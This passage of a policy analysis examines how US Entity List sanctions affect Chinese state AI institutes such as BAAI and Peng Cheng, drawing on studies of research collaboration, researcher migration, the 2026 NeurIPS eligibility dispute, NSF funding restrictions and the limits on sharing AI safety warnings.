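Money is the most obvious difference. Probably no state institute can match Alibaba's budget for training models. A company can also justify buying another 10,000 chips by pointing to future revenue, while an institute has to persuade a ministry or a city government and may then wait years for the machine. Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain III was part of the national plan for 2021 to 2025 and was still in testing in mid-2026, though projects in such a plan don't necessarily have to be finished by the time it ends.

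The institutes also have different jobs. Peng Cheng runs computing facilities for other researchers, BAAI writes software that competing laboratories can share, and the Academy wants tools for physicists and biologists. Once Alibaba released Qwen, a strong general model, for free, spending public money on another would have been hard to justify. An institute that starts from Qwen may therefore be using its budget sensibly, with or without sanctions.

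The countrywide controls probably made both differences matter more. They made compute more expensive, which hurts a laboratory with a fixed budget more than one that can raise capital. Companies could also make up some of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips abroad, as Moonshot did, but a state institute may find it harder to get approval for that. If so, American policy helped widen the gap, but through limits that apply to all of China.

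The institutes' budgets and mission together explain their position better than their listings do. It is harder to judge how much losing staff hurt them. BAAI and Peng Cheng can't match the pay at a successful AI company, and the listings could have driven more people away, which wouldn't show up in the hardware the institutes used.

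## Researchers and foreign collaboration after sanctions

A listing restricts what American suppliers can send to BAAI, but not whom BAAI can hire. An American professor can also still write a paper with BAAI's researchers, because published basic research falls outside US export rules, as 胡 (2026) points out in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper.

That professor could still break the rules, which cover software and unpublished technical know-how as well as goods. Giving BAAI an unreleased program, for example, could require a licence that BIS would probably refuse. A university lawyer who can't tell which parts of a project are safe may advise the professor to drop all of it. When the Commerce Department put several Chinese universities on a milder watch list in April 2019, ChinaFile expected no sudden break but said American universities might "think twice"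 about Chinese partners.

BAAI could also lose staff who want a larger computing cluster or easier travel, and gain researchers who resent the sanction or whom Beijing pays to return to China. Most of these pressures also affect researchers at laboratories that BIS never listed, so the effect of the listing itself is hard to determine.

### Seven listed universities

The closest precedent for BAAI is a group of seven Chinese universities with strong ties to the defence industry, often called the "Seven Sons of National Defence". All seven were on the Entity List by the end of 2020. Lu and Xiao, in *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, collected about 360,000 papers from these universities. The number of joint papers with American institutions grew until 2019 and then fell, whether the Chinese or the American side led the work. The number of joint papers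 with other Chinese institutions and with partners in other countries kept growing through 2023.

This contrast makes the pandemic an unlikely main cause, since it should have disrupted work with France as much as work with the US. But the fall began before BIS had listed all seven universities, and the US government was also refusing visas to more of their students and staff. Lu and Xiao have no comparison group of unlisted universities, and they acknowledge they haven't measured a causal effect.

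Research collaboration between the US and China was shrinking in general, so a comparison group matters. 胡 cites a report from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours diplomatic restraint, which found that US–Chinese joint papers fell by 20 per cent between 2017 and 2024. If the seven universities' joint papers fell by about as much, their listings may have contributed very little to the decline.

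The United States and China still collaborate heavily on AI research. Since 2018 they have produced more joint AI research than any other pair of countries, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Because they are the two largest producers of AI research, they could keep that rank even if their collaboration declined considerably.

### What losing a co-author costs

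Lu and Xiao counted papers, so they can't tell whether the new partners were as good as the old ones. The best evidence on that comes from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to early 2022. It was a law-enforcement campaign against economic espionage, not an export restriction, but many of its cases involved scientists who had failed to disclose Chinese jobs or income. It made American researchers wary of Chinese partners.

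*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compares two groups of Chinese researchers: those who had often worked with Americans but never with Europeans, and those who had often worked with Europeans but never with Americans. After 2018, researchers with American ties lost about 6 per cent of their yearly citations and 9 per cent of their papers in leading journals, relative to those with European ties. They published almost as many papers as before, but with less accomplished co-authors. The most productive researchers in fields dominated by Americans lost the most.

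Aghion and colleagues estimate that a Chinese scientist who loses the American on a four-author paper loses about one whole paper. That is four times the American's share if each author contributes equally. The loss is as large as if the project could not go ahead without the American, but the estimate may also include damage to the scientist's work with other Americans.

Aghion and colleagues calculate that China would have published about 72,000 papers in leading journals in 2021 without the lost collaboration, instead of 60,000. That is a large loss, about one sixth, though they call the overall effect modest because Chinese research kept growing. Their calculation is rough because they attribute the entire fall in joint papers after 2018 to US policy, and the pandemic probably caused some of it. Another study they cite, with a similar design, found a considerably smaller effect on researchers.

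The 6 per cent figure covers the effect of all the restrictions on joint research that Washington introduced in 2018, not just prosecutions, because Aghion and colleagues use "China Initiative" to mean the whole set. It cannot be applied directly to BAAI, whose listing did not threaten any American scientist with investigation. But it is consistent with the World Bank finding that sanctioned firms with a history of American co-inventors suffered most, and it suggests that a listed laboratory's strongest researchers have the most to lose.

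### Citations and doctorates

Chinese researchers were also becoming less likely to read American work and to train in the US. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used published CVs to compare ethnically Chinese science students with other students. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to start a doctorate in the US, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. They became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries, so China did not gain every student the US lost.

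Flynn and colleagues found that the share of references to American work in Chinese papers fell by 4 to 7 per cent compared with references to British work, and by 10 to 12 per cent for recent work. Chinese scientists who had relied heavily on American papers still published as much as those who had relied on British ones. American scientists cited Chinese research as much as before.

That result seems to conflict with the losses Aghion and colleagues found because the two studies measure different things. Flynn and colleagues count papers, while most of the damage reported in *Scientific Isolation?* is to the papers' quality. BAAI's researchers also don't need permission to keep up with American ideas for as long as American laboratories publish them, but co-authors have to agree to work with them, so losing partners probably matters more.

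The changes Flynn and colleagues describe began before the China Initiative and also appeared among ethnically Chinese students who did not come from China. This suggests that a hostile climate was enough to deter people even when no rule applied to them. By the time BIS listed BAAI in March 2025, that climate had lasted about nine years, and many American scientists who were going to avoid Chinese partners had probably already done so.

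The same climate may have helped Chinese recruiters. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the US published 2 to 6 per cent less after 2016 than similar colleagues, and the rate at which they stopped publishing rose by 7 per cent.

### Where Chinese AI researchers train and work

Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who were already in the US have stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 of them who had papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Six years later, 87 still worked at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere.

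The bigger change is among researchers who never left China. The table combines figures from Sheehan and Zhuang with data from *The Economist*. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports some of the *Economist* data.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began their careers or studies in China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who worked in China | 37% | 58% | Nearly 70% |
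| Worked at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | About a third (calculated from the rows above) |

Most of this change came before the countrywide chip controls of October 2022, because researchers had already submitted their papers to that year's conference by then. The share who stayed in China rose by 21 percentage points in the three years to 2022 and by about half as much in the next three. It had less room to rise by then, but these figures are no evidence that the controls, let alone a listing in 2025, caused researchers to stay.

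The simplest explanation is that Chinese employers got better. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that China had few places to work on leading AI models ten years ago and now has many. American visa delays and suspicion of Chinese scientists also encouraged researchers to work in China.

The US didn't run short of Chinese-trained researchers in this period, because China was producing enough for their numbers to grow in both countries. Chinese-trained researchers made up 27 per cent of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2019. By 2022, 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to a study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

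The number of Chinese scientists across all fields who moved home rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to Stanford research described in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). But the number of Chinese scientists working abroad also grew over those years, so the rise doesn't show how much more likely each one became to return. Larger research budgets were among the reasons to return to China, but Silicon Valley often pays two or three times as much.

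The Hoover Institution reached a gloomier conclusion about America's ability to keep researchers in June 2026, after studying the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's main papers. Among those who had worked in more than one country, 70 per cent ended up in China. That figure is weak evidence about retention, because people who write a Chinese company's papers mostly live in China. A similar study of Google's authors would find that most had ended up in America.

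Hoover also found that 145 of the 271 DeepSeek researchers whose affiliations it could trace had spent their entire careers at Chinese institutions. A Chinese laboratory can therefore recruit many of the people it needs without hiring from abroad, and BAAI probably can too.

### Departures from the institutes

It is much harder to find out whether BAAI or Peng Cheng has lost people since being listed. Neither appears to publish staff turnover, and a researcher who moves to a private company could have left for reasons unrelated to the listing.

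Hoover's method would work better. Someone could trace everyone who wrote BAAI's papers in 2024, find out where they worked two years later, and do the same for Shanghai AI Laboratory. If BAAI lost a much larger share, and had not been losing more before March 2025, the listing would be a plausible cause. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

The little evidence available points to opportunities elsewhere. Of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who moved to China, five became professors, two founded companies and two took senior jobs at technology companies, so at most one could have gone mainly to a state laboratory like BAAI. The best known of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot in 2023, so private AI companies were already attracting such researchers two years before BAAI's listing.

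Researchers can also move easily between BAAI and these companies. The heads of Moonshot, Zhipu, Baichuan and ModelBest took part in a discussion at BAAI's conference in June 2024, according to The Wire China. If the listing pushed a good researcher from BAAI to Moonshot, it would hurt BAAI but hardly slow Chinese AI. The move might speed up Chinese AI if Moonshot gave that researcher more computing power.

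There is no clear shortage of new talent at the state institutes. KrASIA lists the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Academy's own university, among the institutions with the most researchers at NeurIPS in 2025, alongside Tsinghua, Google and Peking University. But many of the university's researchers may be students who leave when they graduate.

Beijing may sometimes keep people from leaving. ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute*, a news aggregator page, repeats a report that the authorities stopped the founders of the start-up Manus from travelling abroad while Meta was trying to buy the company. This is weak evidence about state institutes, since Manus was a private company facing a foreign takeover.

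### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026, NeurIPS briefly seemed to ban researchers from organisations on the Entity List. Its handbook for authors ruled out "peer review, editing, and publishing" for any organisation under US sanctions. It linked to a database that included the Entity List, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, a *WIRED* report. Taken literally, the rule would have excluded BAAI and Peng Cheng as well as Huawei.

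The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by calling for a boycott of NeurIPS, and some senior researchers resigned from their roles at the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Two days later, the China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and would instead pay for domestic conferences, or for foreign ones that respected Chinese academics, Baptista reported for Reuters.

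NeurIPS reversed the policy the same day and apologised. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never intended to go beyond what the law required. The conference's corrected rule, in *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes papers only from people and organisations on the Specially Designated Nationals list and from their affiliates. The Treasury uses that list to block dealings with those named on it. It is separate from the Entity List, so BAAI's place on the Entity List doesn't stop its researchers from submitting papers.

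They don't need an American visa to present them either. This year's main meeting is in Sydney, with smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris.

The wider ban lasted two weeks at most, so it can have had very little direct effect on research. It happened because the organisers linked to the wrong list and nobody caught the error before publication, which shows how the effects of a trade listing can spread by mistake. The ban also gave Chinese scientific bodies a reason to direct researchers towards domestic conferences, including researchers whose institutions were not on any American list.

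### American funders adopt the list

Research funders may deliberately impose the kind of restriction that NeurIPS imposed by accident. On 8 July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides about a quarter of federal money for basic research at American universities, announced a planned ban in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. It would forbid grant holders to use NSF money for work with organisations on several US lists, or with their employees. Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026) reports that the Entity List is one of these lists. Leading researchers on NSF projects could not hold a post at the listed organisations or take research funding from them.

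Quaggin (2026) reports in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that NSF has until now judged such partnerships case by case. Under the ban, an Entity List designation would directly affect joint research at the agency for the first time. An American professor with an NSF grant could no longer take a part-time job at BAAI, even if neither had bought or sold anything.

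The ban's reach depends on what counts as collaboration. Guancha's *美国科研新规损人不利己* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, notes that it was unclear whether co-authoring a paper would count. The National Institutes of Health already treats co-authorship as one factor in deciding whether a grant holder has broken its rules on foreign partners.

Universities may be cautious in the meantime, because NSF would require them to certify that they comply. The law firm Steptoe warns in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* that they could be liable under the False Claims Act, which punishes false statements made to obtain government money.

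NSF intends to apply the policy in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The guidance that would contain it was still a draft in September, according to *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* (Neely, 2026). The policy therefore can't explain anything BAAI or Peng Cheng did in 2025.

The Pentagon has gone further with its own list of Chinese institutions. Since the start of fiscal 2026, it has been unable to fund basic research involving any of them. The list now has 130 institutions, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risk. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading civilian universities. American scientists with military funding may therefore avoid the two universities, whether or not they are on the Entity List.

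If NSF's ban takes effect, it will allow a better test than any so far of how a listing affects collaboration. Economists could compare joint papers at BAAI before and after the ban with those at a similar laboratory on none of the lists. But Guancha reports that the White House budget office has proposed forbidding federally funded work with Chinese entities in general. That would put listed and unlisted laboratories in much the same position, so the test might not last.

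### BAAI's complaint and shared safety work

BAAI argued from the start that its listing would harm more than its own research. Chen quoted it as saying the decision had "seriously undermined open cooperation in global AI". *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), published in China's state-run *China Daily*, relayed BAAI's statement that it takes an active part in international dialogues on AI safety. *The Wire China* also expected the listing to make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks.

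These were predictions, and BAAI had an obvious interest in making them. There seems to be no public account of a joint safety project ending because of the listing. But such a project could end without publicity if an American laboratory decided not to send an invitation.

The law does not restrict most safety work that is done publicly. BAAI's researchers can discuss risks with American colleagues, sign joint statements and publish the results of safety tests. Sharing information that is too dangerous to publish is more difficult.

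Suppose an American laboratory finds a way to make AI models explain how to build a biological weapon, and wants BAAI to check whether its open models have the same weakness. Publishing the method would help attackers. Sending it to BAAI privately could require an export licence, which BIS would be expected to refuse, though sending it to an unlisted Chinese laboratory might not require one. BAAI should receive such a warning because people have downloaded its models hundreds of millions of times.

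American companies may have been unwilling to share such information with a state-backed laboratory in Beijing even without the listing. If so, the listing has prevented little safety cooperation so far, but it would make it harder for the two countries' laboratories to start sharing warnings if both governments later wanted them to.
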